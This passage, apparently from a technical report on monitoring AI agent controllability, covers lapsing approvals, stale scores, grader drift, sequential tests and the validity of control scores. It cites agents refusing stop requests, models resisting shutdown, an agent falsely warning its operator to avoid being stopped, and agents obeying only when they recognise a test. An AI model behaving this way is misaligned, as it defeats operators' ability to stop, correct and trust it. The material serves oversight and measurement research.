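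There is little evidence for any of this yet. Srivastava describes the intervals as illustrative defaults, and the register exists only as a demonstration script applied to an invented refund agent. Levy and Berger ran a prototype auditor on six scenarios they wrote themselves, and it reached the expected conclusion in all six. They note that an auditor built on a language model can drift too.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly proposes combining a validity period with a machine-readable list of events that void a result. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends asking how long an AI developer's safety case (its structured argument that a system is safe) will hold, why, and which observed behaviour would invalidate it. A company could ask its own testers the same questions before release, while they still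 remember their assumptions.

### Approvals that lapse

An agent can keep working after its result in the register has expired. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that cancels an approval when the facts behind it change. In the paper's example, an AI agent that handles insurance claims is allowed to approve those below $5,000 without senior review, and it approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The software recorded the amount as one of the facts behind the approval, so it cancels the permission to pay and sends the claim to a senior reviewer. The old approval would stay cancelled even if the estimate later returned to $4,800.

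The coding company could treat permission to run the agent overnight in the same way, basing it on the model version, instructions and tool list. If an engineer added a tool at 5 pm, the permission would lapse and the agent would not run until somebody had checked the change.

Bhadane and colleagues used 42 scripted cases to compare their software with a version that never rechecked an approval. Their software caught all 15 approvals that had become outdated, while the other version caught none. Of the 23 actions that should not have gone ahead, one had an external effect with their software, compared with 15 with the other version. However, their software sent 33% of proposed actions to a human, compared with 12% for the other version.

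The comparison is lopsided because the weaker version was designed without the ability to recheck anything. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that a simple check of the amount just before payment would also have caught the $7,200 claim. They also wrote the cases and specified which facts mattered in each. In five more cases full of irrelevant events, software that treated every change as relevant repeated its decision 74 times and cancelled five approvals unnecessarily. Software that was given the relevant facts did neither, but a real company would have to work out those facts itself.

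Shajari's design deals with actions that are already queued. It numbers each version of the agent's authority. If a trading order is approved under version 41 and new evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, the authority becomes version 42 and the system rejects the queued order. This also matters for stopping an agent, because the agent may have queued several actions before its permission lapsed. Shajari tested the design in scripted scenarios with a simulated broker. Neither set of tests measured whether an agent had become harder to stop.

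### Old inputs in a current score

Per-run scoring can use new runs as they arrive, but even a newly computed score may rest on old measurements. In Sahoo's invented mission, the correction component is 0.92 at minute 0, before anyone could have corrected the drones, so this value presumably comes from certification. It is 0.90 at minute 23, still before the first correction. The interpretation component also moves between 0.95 and 0.91 with no new measurement to explain the change.

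A synchronisation component lowers the score as the last checkpoint gets older, but Sahoo has no similar rule for an old correction ratio. Suppose an engineer corrects the coding agent at 9 am and it complies fully, so its correction ratio is 1.0. By 3 pm the software has condensed the conversation twice and someone has connected the agent to a production database. The dashboard still displays the 9 am result of 1.0, and may update the timestamp beside it every minute.

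Averaging and slow grading cause similar delays. Suppose the company replays 40 runs a day with one stop request each, and the dashboard shows the non-compliance rate over the last 200 replays. An update raises the true rate from 2% to 20%. A day later, only 40 of the 200 replays involve the new version, so the dashboard's expected rate is 5.6%. If the grader also takes a day to return its labels, the dashboard still shows about 2% at that point, and its expected rate doesn't reach 20% until six days after the update. A shorter window would show changes sooner, but the added noise would make real changes harder to detect.

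How often each component needs to be measured again depends on how fast the thing it describes changes. Similarly, *ChurnBench* (2026) found that the staleness of cached data that agents read depended on the refresh schedule and on how quickly the underlying facts changed; the age of the cache did not explain it. By analogy, a six-hour-old correction ratio may be out of date if the agent's memory changes on every run, while a week-old check of a fixed list of permissions may still be valid.

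### Reporting age and widening uncertainty

An operator can avoid most of this confusion by storing each measurement with the time it was taken, the configuration it describes, the number of observations and the version of the grader. The dashboard for the coding agent might then look like this at 3 pm on the day after the update:

| Component | Value | Age | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 1.0 | 6 hours, 2 condensed conversations | One correction |
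| Refused stop requests | 2% | 1 to 6 days | 200 replays, all of the previous version |
| Interpretation | 0.95 | Since March | Panel test of the previous version |

An overall score should appear with the age of its oldest input. If the score is the minimum of its component scores, the operator should also see the age of the lowest one.

If the company has to use an old value, it should widen the uncertainty around it. For the March test, the upper bound on the non-compliance rate was 5.8%. Let s be the probability that nothing relevant has changed since, and u the rate after a relevant change. A rough upper estimate for the next request is

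s × 5.8% + (1 − s) × u

The table uses the earlier assumption that each of four components has a 2% chance per week of changing in a way that matters.

| Weeks since the test | Chance that nothing relevant has changed | Estimate if u = 20% | Estimate if u = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 92% | 6.9% | 13% |
| 4 | 72% | 9.7% | 32% |
| 13 | 35% | 15% | 67% |

These planning figures are no longer 95% bounds, because they combine a confidence bound with assumed probabilities. They depend most on u, and nobody has good data on it. The last column is very cautious because the company can't rule out a very large jump, given that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 differed by 95 percentage points.

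A second method is to give old observations less weight. If the company gives the 50 March runs half weight, they count as 25 and the bound rises to 11.3%. Ten new clean runs then lower it to 8.2%. This is convenient for scores that receive a few new observations each week, but a fixed weight doesn't account for what the company knows. Half weight may be too low if the change log has no new entries, and even a tenth may be too high after a new model release. The company should reduce the weight only to allow for changes it can't see, and apply the rules in the register when it knows of a change.

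At some point an old value should be dropped from the score. But if the score is the minimum of its components, dropping one could raise it, which would reward the company for not measuring. Sahoo's rule for a missed checkpoint is better. It allows the agent to take only reversible actions until someone restores synchronisation, and an operator could apply the same rule to an expired correction ratio.

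Some retests can be small. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots, recommends targeted tests after minor changes and re-evaluating the system after major ones. If four components each have a 10% chance of changing per week, about 18 weeks a year will include at least one change. Repeating a 300-run stop test in each of those weeks would take about 5,400 runs a year, while a short 29-run test would take about 520. The short test would catch a severe change, but an agent that had started to ignore one request in twenty would still pass it 23% of the time.

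## Telling a change in the agent from noise, new tasks and a changed grader

Suppose the company replays 200 stop requests a month. Its coding agent refuses two in May (1%) and six in June (3%). The agent may have become harder to stop, but noise, new tasks or a changed grader could also produce this increase.

| Cause | What might have happened in June | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The same agent happened to refuse more often | Repeat identical probes several times |
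| Different tasks | Engineers gave the agent more long migrations | Compare results within each type of task |
| Changed grader | The grader began to count slow stops as refusals | Regrade a fixed set of old trajectories |
| Changed agent | The agent became less willing to stop | Repeat a fixed set of probes |

Several causes can operate at once. If the agent and the grader run on the same provider's model, a single update can change both.

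### How much a score moves by chance

The company's 1% refusal rate is an estimate based on two refusals in May. If the true rate were exactly 1%, six or more refusals in 200 probes would occur about 1.6% of the time. But if we assume only that the rate was the same in both months, six or more of the eight refusals would fall in June about 14% of the time.

This calculation needs no data on agents, but it assumes that probes are independent. Repeated runs show how much a particular agent varies. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve configurations of coding agents ten times each on the 500 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The share of bugs fixed differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between a configuration's best and worst runs. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation, and runs often diverged within the first few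 percent of their text. Detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36, according to a power analysis cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026).

Some agents vary much more than others. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), repeating 50 tasks changed the result on 18% of them for a GPT model and on 46% for Claude Sonnet. The 46% is uncertain, because a separate set of Sonnet repeats, on the 87 tasks from which those 50 came, found variation on only 25%. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra got the same score in all five runs on 48 of 50 computer-use tasks. The company therefore has to measure its own agent's variation.

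A steady average can also hide large variation in individual results. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one configuration five times, and the overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet half of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others.

All of these studies measured task success. Two other papers measured refusals, but of harmful requests rather than stop requests. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the flip rate between repeats averaged 7.8% at temperature zero and 19.4% at temperature one. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts changed between identical runs, although the changes in the two directions almost cancelled out. If stop requests are similar, one probe that changes from "stopped" to "refused" is weak evidence that the agent has changed.

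When a probe fails, the company can repeat it twenty times. One refusal in twenty suggests an occasional lapse, while twenty refusals mean the agent reliably refuses in that situation. Both kinds of failure occurred when *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested models on aircraft emergency procedures. GPT-5.6 Sol left out 25 steps in its failed runs but carried out 88% of them in another run of the same task. However, 65% of its unmet goals and safety violations recurred in another run.

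### A different mix of tasks

Suppose the agent refuses 0.5% of stop requests in short runs and 5.5% in long ones. In May, 10% of the runs were long, so the overall rate was 1.0%. In June the engineers started a migration project and half of the runs were long, so the overall rate rose to 3.0% even though the agent's refusal rate for each run length had not changed.

The company can see this by comparing short runs with short runs and long runs with long runs. If it wants a single number, it can apply June's rates for short and long runs to May's mix, which gives 1.0% again. It should also keep the 3.0% figure, because its engineers did face three times as many refusals in June.

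Runs can also be grouped by features other than length. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) identifies three things that operators monitor separately: the workload, the tools, and the agent's memory and retrieved documents. Replays also need to place the stop request at similar points in the run, since the refusal rate can depend on when the request comes.

Comparing within groups also reveals changes that barely show in the overall rate. If a tenth of runs were long and their refusal rate doubled from 5.5% to 11%, the overall rate would rise only from 1.0% to 1.55%. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found the same problem in a simulation of chatbot monitoring. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild drop in quality confined to one topic, while a monitor that tracked each topic separately detected it with the same budget.

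### Regrading old trajectories

To check the grader, the company can set aside some old trajectories, have people label them, and have the grader rescore them regularly. Changes in the agent can't affect these scores because the trajectories stay the same. If the scores move by more than the grader's usual variation, the grader must have changed.

Li combined monitoring of new outputs with repeated scoring of fixed items that have human labels. If only the scores for new outputs fall, the system attributes the change to the product. If the scores for the fixed items move away from their human labels, it attributes the change to the grader, even if the scores for new outputs fell slightly earlier, because a changed grader makes those scores unreliable too.

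Li tested the method on simulated streams built from human-rated chatbot answers and summaries. With 200 fixed items and one regrading for every five new outputs, the system detected a grader switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 streams of answers and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. With 50 items and one regrading for every twenty outputs, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 streams of each kind. When a simulated change made the grader much harsher, the system with the smaller set wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 streams of answers, because the monitor for new outputs raised an alarm long before the monitor for fixed items did.

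Comparing average scores is not enough to detect a changed grader. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had the old and new versions of three models grade the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient, by about 0.3 standard deviations. The new Gemma was stricter on a specially constructed set of proposals, but on a broader set the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The new Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, and more than half of the proposals in its top 30% changed. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so its written output did not reveal the fault. Control scores from such a grader would look stable because it had stopped distinguishing between runs.

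Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each problem. If all scores have moved by the same amount, a correction is enough. If the order has changed, the company has to regrade its old trajectories with the new grader before comparing months. If nearly every trajectory gets the same score, the company shouldn't use the new grader. They estimate that the company can identify which problem is present with about 200 gradings of fixed items.

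The company should keep the human labels as well as the old grader's scores, because the old grader may become unavailable. During the research for *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a provider restricted access to one of the graders. The same study found that regrading 20 essays caught four of five shifts between grader versions. But some of those shifts were large, up to 13% of the scale, and a small increase in false refusals would be much harder to find.

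A simple rule, such as checking whether the agent issued a stop command, is more stable than a model's judgment, but programmers can change rules too. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* originally gave a consistency score of zero to any task that an agent sometimes completed and sometimes failed, because of an error in the formula. Correcting the formula changed the scores for the same runs. An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts at a task now scores 0.36 instead of zero.

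### When most flags are false

Even a grader that hasn't changed makes mistakes, and when refusals are rare, most of its flags can be false. Suppose the agent refuses 0.5% of stop requests, and the grader catches 90% of real refusals (its sensitivity) but wrongly flags 2% of the runs in which the agent stopped (its false-positive rate). In 10,000 runs with a stop request, the grader flags 45 of the 50 refusals and 199 of the 9,950 runs in which the agent stopped. Only 45 of the 244 flags, or 18%, are real, and the grader flags 2.44% of runs, almost five times the true refusal rate.

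Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction from epidemiology:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Here it gives (2.44% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) = 0.5%, which is correct. Now suppose the grader's false-positive rate rises to 3% without anyone noticing. The flagged rate rises to 3.44%, and the correction still subtracts 2%:

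(3.44% − 2%) ÷ 88% ≈ 1.6%

The estimated refusal rate has more than tripled, and the agent hasn't changed at all.

The company would have to regrade many old runs to notice that the false-positive rate has risen from 2% to 3%. With 200 old runs in which the agent obeyed, it would expect six false flags instead of four. For an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a one-sided 5% test, it would need about 1,400 such runs. It would need fewer if it chose borderline cases, such as runs in which the agent saved its work before stopping, because a change in the grader is more likely to show up in them. But borderline cases can exaggerate the change, as the constructed proposals did for Gemma, so they aren't reliable for estimating the new false-positive rate.

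Measuring the false-positive rate accurately in the first place is even harder. Under Lee and colleagues' uncertainty formula, estimating the refusal rate to within half a percentage point requires about 3,850 hand-labelled runs in which the agent obeyed, even with unlimited probes. Real calibration sets are often much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and corrected for its errors using 164 labelled pairs. The model wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-positive rate of 3.2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 9%.

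For rare refusals, it takes less work to have a person read every flagged run. In the example, that is 244 trajectories out of 10,000. The reader confirms 45 refusals, and dividing by the sensitivity of 90% gives the correct total of 50. If the false-positive rate then rises to 3%, the reader has about 100 more trajectories to read, but the estimate stays the same.

This doesn't help with the refusals that the grader misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a model grading conversations with agents handling transactions caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. A near-zero flag rate from such a grader is almost no guide to how many defects there are. The company therefore also needs to read a sample of unflagged runs or test the grader on known refusals.

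A grader can also miss refusals by returning no score. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes safety graders that used up their output limit on hidden reasoning before producing a score. If the software counts a missing score as "no refusal", the measured refusal rate falls. The dashboard should count missing scores separately.

The grader's error rates can also change when only the agent changes. Lee and colleagues' correction works for a new mix of cases as long as the grader's error rates stay the same, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that these rates can depend on the model being graded. On biology questions, one grader was fairly good at judging one model's answers and barely better than chance on another's. When Fiedler used the grader's error rates on one model to correct the results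 for both, the comparison ranked the worse model first with high confidence. Similarly, a new version of the coding agent might refuse more politely, and the grader might miss more of its refusals. After an update, people should label some of the new agent's trajectories as well as some of the old agent's.

### Repeating fixed probes

To find out whether the agent itself has changed, the company can run a fixed set of probes on the current agent every week. Each probe keeps the same recorded history, stop request and cut point. The mix of tasks therefore can't change, and if a simple rule or a person does the grading, any difference in the results comes from chance or a change in the agent. The probes should cover the situations that matter most, because a fixed set can't reveal a problem that appears only in new kinds of work.

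The remaining problem is how to separate a real change from chance. Suppose the company wants to detect a rise in the refusal rate from 1% to 3%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The usual approximation gives the number of independent probes:

n = ((1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 236

The approximation slightly underestimates how many probes are needed for such rare events. With 236 probes, the company would have to set the alarm at six refusals, because a threshold of five would give a false alarm 9% of the time when the agent hadn't changed. It would then detect a rise to 3% only 71% of the time. Keeping false alarms to 5% and detecting the rise 80% of the time takes about 262 probes. Running that many would take about a week at 40 replays a day, but more than a year at 20 live probes a month.

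A company that monitors its agent won't want to wait for the full number before looking at the results. If it runs a separate test every day and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in thirty days is

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 79%

Retesting a moving window after each new result has a similar effect. Li tried this on the regraded scores and got false alarms in 75% of the streams of chatbot answers in which nothing had changed.

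### A test that can be checked after every probe

A sequential likelihood ratio avoids this problem. After each probe, the company asks how much more likely the result would be if the refusal rate were 3% than if it were 1%. A refusal is three times as likely (0.03 ÷ 0.01), and compliance is slightly less likely (0.97 ÷ 0.99). The company multiplies these ratios together as results arrive, or equivalently adds their logarithms:

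- each refusal adds ln 3, or about 1.10
- each compliance subtracts about 0.02
- the alarm goes off when the total reaches ln 20, or about 3.0

The alarm would go off after three refusals in the first 17 probes, four in the first 72, or five in the first 127.

The company can check the total as often as it likes because of how the ratio behaves when nothing has changed. If the refusal rate really is 1%, the expected multiplier for each probe is

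0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97 ÷ 0.99) = 0.03 + 0.97 = 1

The ratio therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Someone who starts with $1 and plays fair games without going into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) uses this result, Ville's inequality, to monitor an agent's steps within a run. For a false-alarm probability of α, the threshold is 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%.

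*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* notes that the false-alarm guarantee doesn't require independent probes. It holds as long as the chance of a refusal on each probe, given all earlier results, is at most 1%. Ten copies of the same run would break this condition because their results are likely to be correlated, so the company should use one copy per run for this test.

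The test also depends on the refusal rate it is designed to detect. With these numbers, the total tends to rise only if the actual refusal rate is above about 1.8%, so a rise to 1.5% might never set off the alarm, while a rise to 20% would set it off after about 17 probes on average. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) warns more generally that a monitor aimed at one kind of change may have little power to detect others. *Limits of Statistical Assurance* averages the likelihood ratios for many possible higher rates, so the company doesn't have to choose just one.

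This test should count only refusals that a person has confirmed, not raw flags from an imperfect grader. In the example above, an agent with a true refusal rate of 0.5% produced flags at a rate of 2.44%, so a test based on an expected rate of 1% would almost certainly raise an alarm eventually.

### Comparison with CUSUM

The likelihood ratio is slow to detect a change in an agent that has worked well for a long time. After 500 probes at a refusal rate of 1%, the total is about −4.6 on average. If the rate then rises to 3%, the total has to climb to 3.0, which takes about 600 probes.

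CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, fixes this by resetting the total to zero whenever it would become negative. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to work by Page in 1954 and applies it to models in use, where the users, the tools and the models themselves can all change. CUSUM has a long record with yes-or-no outcomes. According to *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026), its first major use in the field was to check whether a surgeon's patients had begun to die more often.

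The table compares the methods for a rise from 1% to 3%, assuming independent probes. The CUSUM figures and the average delays are approximate.

| | One fixed test | Likelihood ratio | CUSUM, same threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms at a rate of 1% | 5% per test | At most 5%, however long it runs | About one per 2,700 probes |
| Detection if the rate is 3% from the start | 80% chance after 262 probes | After about 260 probes on average | After about 190 |
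| Detection if the rise comes after 500 probes | 80% chance with 262 new probes | After about 600 more | After about 190 more |

CUSUM is faster because it allows for eventual false alarms. Users usually judge it by the average number of observations between false alarms, which *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart* (2026) calls the traditional measure for long runs. At 40 replays a day, the company would get a false alarm about every ten weeks. If an alarm only means that someone reads a few trajectories and repeats the failed probes, that rate seems acceptable in exchange for finding a real change within five days. If an alarm automatically takes the agent out of service, the company may prefer the likelihood ratio, or a higher threshold for CUSUM.

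In Li's experiments, a relative of CUSUM called Page–Hinkley detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8% of the streams of chatbot answers, compared with 97% for a sequential test with a guarantee like that of the likelihood ratio. This doesn't show that CUSUM is a poor choice for stop requests, because the data were regraded scores instead of refusals. Li also set Page–Hinkley's threshold to allow a false alarm in at most 10% of whole streams, which gives up most of the speed that a reset normally provides.

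If the company monitors several types of task separately, each monitor adds to the chance of a false alarm. Li compensates by raising the likelihood-ratio threshold in proportion to the number of monitors. With five types of task, the threshold rises from 20 to 100, or from 3.0 to 4.6 in natural logs. Each monitor then needs about 120 more probes to detect a rise to 3%, and it receives only the probes for its own type of task.

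### The Agent Stability Index

Probes measure one kind of behaviour directly. In January, *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposed the Agent Stability Index, which instead combines twelve measures of how much a group of cooperating agents has changed.

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent inputs; similarity of reasoning; match between confidence and accuracy |
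| Tool use | 0.25 | Which tools the agents choose; the order in which they use them; the settings they pass to them |
| Coordination | 0.25 | How often agents agree; messages needed to hand over a task; whether agents keep to their roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of responses; new types of error; share of interactions in which a person overrides or corrects the agents |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability, and counts for a third of its group. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The index covers a sliding window of the latest 50 interactions and signals drift when it is below 0.75 in three consecutive windows.

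Rath doesn't say how far the window moves each time. If it moves by one interaction, three consecutive windows share 48 of their 50 interactions, so requiring three low readings does little to rule out chance. If the windows don't overlap, the rule needs 150 interactions, but the median workflow in the paper has 127.

The paper's results come from 847 workflows that Rath simulated, not from deployed agents, and the simulation also supplied the correct answers. The index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions, and agents that had drifted completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. These numbers reflect the simulation's assumptions, and Rath doesn't compare them with real logs. The limitations section confusingly refers to enterprise applications and observation windows of up to 18 months, as if the data came from real systems.

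The index also can't separate a change in the agent from noise, new tasks or a changed grader. A new kind of task would change which tools the agents use and how long their responses are, so the index would fall even if the agents responded to any given task exactly as before.

An agent can be stable without being controllable. An agent that has ignored every stop request since its first day hasn't changed, so its stability index can stay high. An update that makes it obey them might lower the index if it also changes how the agent uses its tools.

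The only measure that comes close to measuring control is the share of interactions in which a person overrides or corrects the agents, and it makes up a fifteenth of the index. If it fell from 1 to 0 while everything else stayed perfect, the index would still be 0.93, far above the alarm level. This measure also doesn't record whether the agents obeyed.

A fall in the index could still be a reason to run the fixed probes early, because an agent that has started using its tools differently may also respond differently to a stop request.

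## Whether the score measures controllability

Even after the company has ruled out noise, new tasks and a changed grader, its control score may be measuring something other than controllability, such as how tidily the agent works. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is named after. The idea comes from psychological testing, where a personality test can't be checked by observing personality directly. Controllability is easier to observe, because an operator can send a stop request and see how the agent responds. But most runs contain no stop request, so a per-run score is usually an indirect estimate of how the agent would respond to one.

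AI researchers often skip this check. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and even a claim that the design captured what users want could count as evidence. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so practice may have improved since.

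*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) recommends writing down an explicit definition before building the measurement. The company might narrow "controllability" to "the share of authorised stop requests after which the agent does no more work on its task". Engineers can then debate whether that definition is right separately from whether the replays measure it well. Many AI researchers go straight from the broad idea to a procedure, which makes it hard to tell what they have measured. For instance, the paper by He and colleagues describes correctability in a sentence but doesn't specify which features of a log count towards it.

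*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the claims that people draw from a result. Its example is a model with high maths scores, which may reason well in general or may just be good at maths tests. Similarly, a high interruptibility score from ProcCtrlBench's log doesn't establish that the agent would actually stop when told to.

Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence about validity. Four of them are especially useful for control scores:

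| Kind of validity | Question to ask about a control score |
|---|---|
| Content | Does it cover all the ways an operator might need to control the agent? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of control? |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of competence and gullibility? |
| Predictive | Does it predict how the agent responds to later corrections? |

### What the scores cover

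None of the main measures covers every part of controllability.

| | Stopping | Following a correction | Keeping to a restriction | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlBench | No | No | Yes, mixed with refusing harm | No |
| ShutdownMod | Yes, in the model's reply | No | No | No |
| Control Quality Score | Only as a large correction | Yes, when someone issues one | Partly, for groups of agents | Assumed to work |
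| ProcCtrlBench | Inferred from the log | Inferred from the log | No | No |

They also miss agents that prevent the request. *ShutdownMod* acknowledges that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would count as fully compliant. Suppose an engineer is about to stop the coding agent, and it writes that stopping now would corrupt the database. The warning is helpful if it is true, but if it is false, the agent has escaped control and the log contains no refused request. A grader would have to check the claim against the database.

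A narrow measure is fine if the company describes it narrowly, with a clear statement such as "stopped in 98% of replays". Calling the agent "98% controllable" would imply evidence about corrections, restrictions and enforcement that the replays don't provide.

### Agreement between measures

If two tests measure the same property, they should rank agents similarly. Ranked by their published non-compliance rates, ShutdownMod's seven models come in a similar order on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. But both tests use the same request wordings and the same way of responding, so this shared method may account for some of the agreement.

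On Terminal-Bench, the correlation between model rankings on signed and unsigned requests drops to only about 0.5 if every reply that didn't register a stop counts as a failure. Seven models are too few to estimate the correlation well under either scoring method. Still, a company that chooses an agent because it obeys signed requests shouldn't assume that it also obeys an engineer who just types "stop".

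*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that using the same procedure everywhere is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. For example, if one agent program logs its plans and another doesn't, the same grader may rate the first as easier to follow even when an engineer watching both would find them equally easy to follow.

The company can also check the score against an agent it has deliberately made harder to stop. It could add "always finish a migration you have started" to the agent's instructions, confirm with staged stop requests that the agent now refuses them more often, and then compute the control score for ordinary runs of both versions. If the scores are the same, they don't detect this kind of disobedience. Wallach and colleagues call this hypothesis validity, because it tests whether the measurements confirm something already known.

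### Control, competence and gullibility

A control score should also differ from measures of other things. ProcCtrlBench's control score has a correlation of about 0.95 with task success, so a linear fit on task success would account for about 90% of the variation in the control score (0.95² ≈ 0.90).

The control score overlaps even more with the benchmark's own defect scores. Calculated from the published table, its correlation with the score for context management, which covers problems such as outdated text left in the agent's context, is 0.99. He and colleagues write that control preservation is "not merely the inverse of defect burden", because a run can have many defects and still offer good points for intervention. That may be true of individual runs, but the averages for whole configurations don't show it.

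One explanation is that a single underlying quality drives everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses latent factor models to study this kind of overlap. In the simplest version, each standardised score is

score = loading × hidden factor + error

and, if the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two scores is the product of their loadings. If control and task success had loadings of 0.97 and 0.98 on general competence, their correlation would be 0.95 even if the control score contained nothing specific to control.

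An agent's competence may be a poor predictor of whether it obeys. In Palisade's trials, the three most capable of the thirteen models resisted shutdown most often when nothing in the instructions told them to accept it. A control score that rose with competence would have rated these models the most controllable. Palisade's tasks differ from ProcCtrlBench's, so this doesn't prove that ProcCtrlBench's control score is wrong. But a useful validation set should include capable agents that disobey and weak agents that obey.

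An agent's skill with the required format can also affect its result on a stop test. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks required structured output formats, and recommend testing format skills separately. To do that, the company could send a correctly signed stop request to an agent with no task to finish. An agent that still doesn't return a valid stop probably has trouble with the protocol, since it has no work to protect.

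A gullible agent can look controllable because it stops for anyone. A simple correction is to take the share of genuine stop requests the agent accepts and subtract the share of planted ones it accepts. With ShutdownMod's unsigned requests on Terminal-Bench, this lowers Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 96% to about 15 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 93% to about 78. These differences are rough because each model received only 32 planted requests, all with the same wording.

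### A warning from image analysis

*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for caution about judging runs by their process. It gave agents 16 image-analysis tasks from published biology studies, such as counting cells or tracking bacteria. Each run received an outcome score, based on the published study's results, and a process score. For the process score, a model checked the agent's code, figures and reports against a rubric written by experts.

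An expert cell biologist also reviewed 20 runs item by item, and the expert's process scores had a correlation of −0.03 with the outcomes. With so few runs, the 95% interval is roughly −0.47 to 0.42, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Across 282 runs, the automatic process score had a correlation of 0.29 with the outcome, but only 0.09 excluding the runs with outcomes near zero. The scoring model gave almost no run a process score below 0.5, which left little room to separate good runs from bad ones.

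The same pattern appeared across agents. Of the six agent programs running on GPT-5.6 Sol, Agentic-J had the highest average process score (0.87) and the second-lowest average outcome (0.55). An agent can document every step of an analysis even if it chose the wrong method at the start.

In the study by Pan and colleagues, the automatic grader agreed with the expert on 87% of the rubric items that both could decide, and two other models did about as well. But when the researchers combined the items into a score for each run, the correlation between the expert's scores and the grader's was only 0.54. The validation by He and colleagues covers individual defects, so the run-level control score could be poor even if their detectors find defects accurately.

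*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) models how validity problems compound across the stages of an automated evaluation. In a control score, for example, software might omit a tool result when converting the log, which could cause a detector to misclassify a useful step as dead and the formula to lower the score for interruptibility. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) validates the grading instrument because a sound theory doesn't guarantee a working instrument.

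BIABench concerns scientific accuracy, so its correlations can't be assumed to hold for stop requests. Process and outcome may be more closely related for control, because an agent that ignores its plan might also ignore an engineer, but that has to be shown with data. BIABench's practice of excluding rubric items that the grader can't decide and reporting their share separately is still worth copying, because it keeps missing evidence from counting as good or bad behaviour.

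### Agents that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour in both staged tests and live probes. A staged container full of fake cloud keys may look artificial, and so may a live probe in which an engineer interrupts a routine edit for no apparent reason.

ShutdownMod's two judge models could usually tell tests from real conversations. With a cutoff of 0.95 on their combined ratings, they correctly classified 90.0% of the tests and 91.8% of the real conversations in a set of labelled transcripts. The cutoff was chosen using the same transcripts, so these figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

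Suppose an agent recognised tests equally well, obeyed every stop request it took for a test, and ignored half of the others. It would mistake 10% of tests for real use and ignore half of the stop requests in them, so its measured non-compliance rate would be 5%. In real use, it would correctly recognise 91.8% of conversations as real and ignore half of the stop requests in those, so its non-compliance rate would be about 46%.

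This is a deliberately bad case. Awareness of being tested can also make an agent look less controllable. This may have happened in *The Pushback Paradox*, where Claude Opus 4.6 disobeyed orders that it called a test or a manipulation. Counting such remarks doesn't give the full rate of awareness, because a model may not voice its suspicion.

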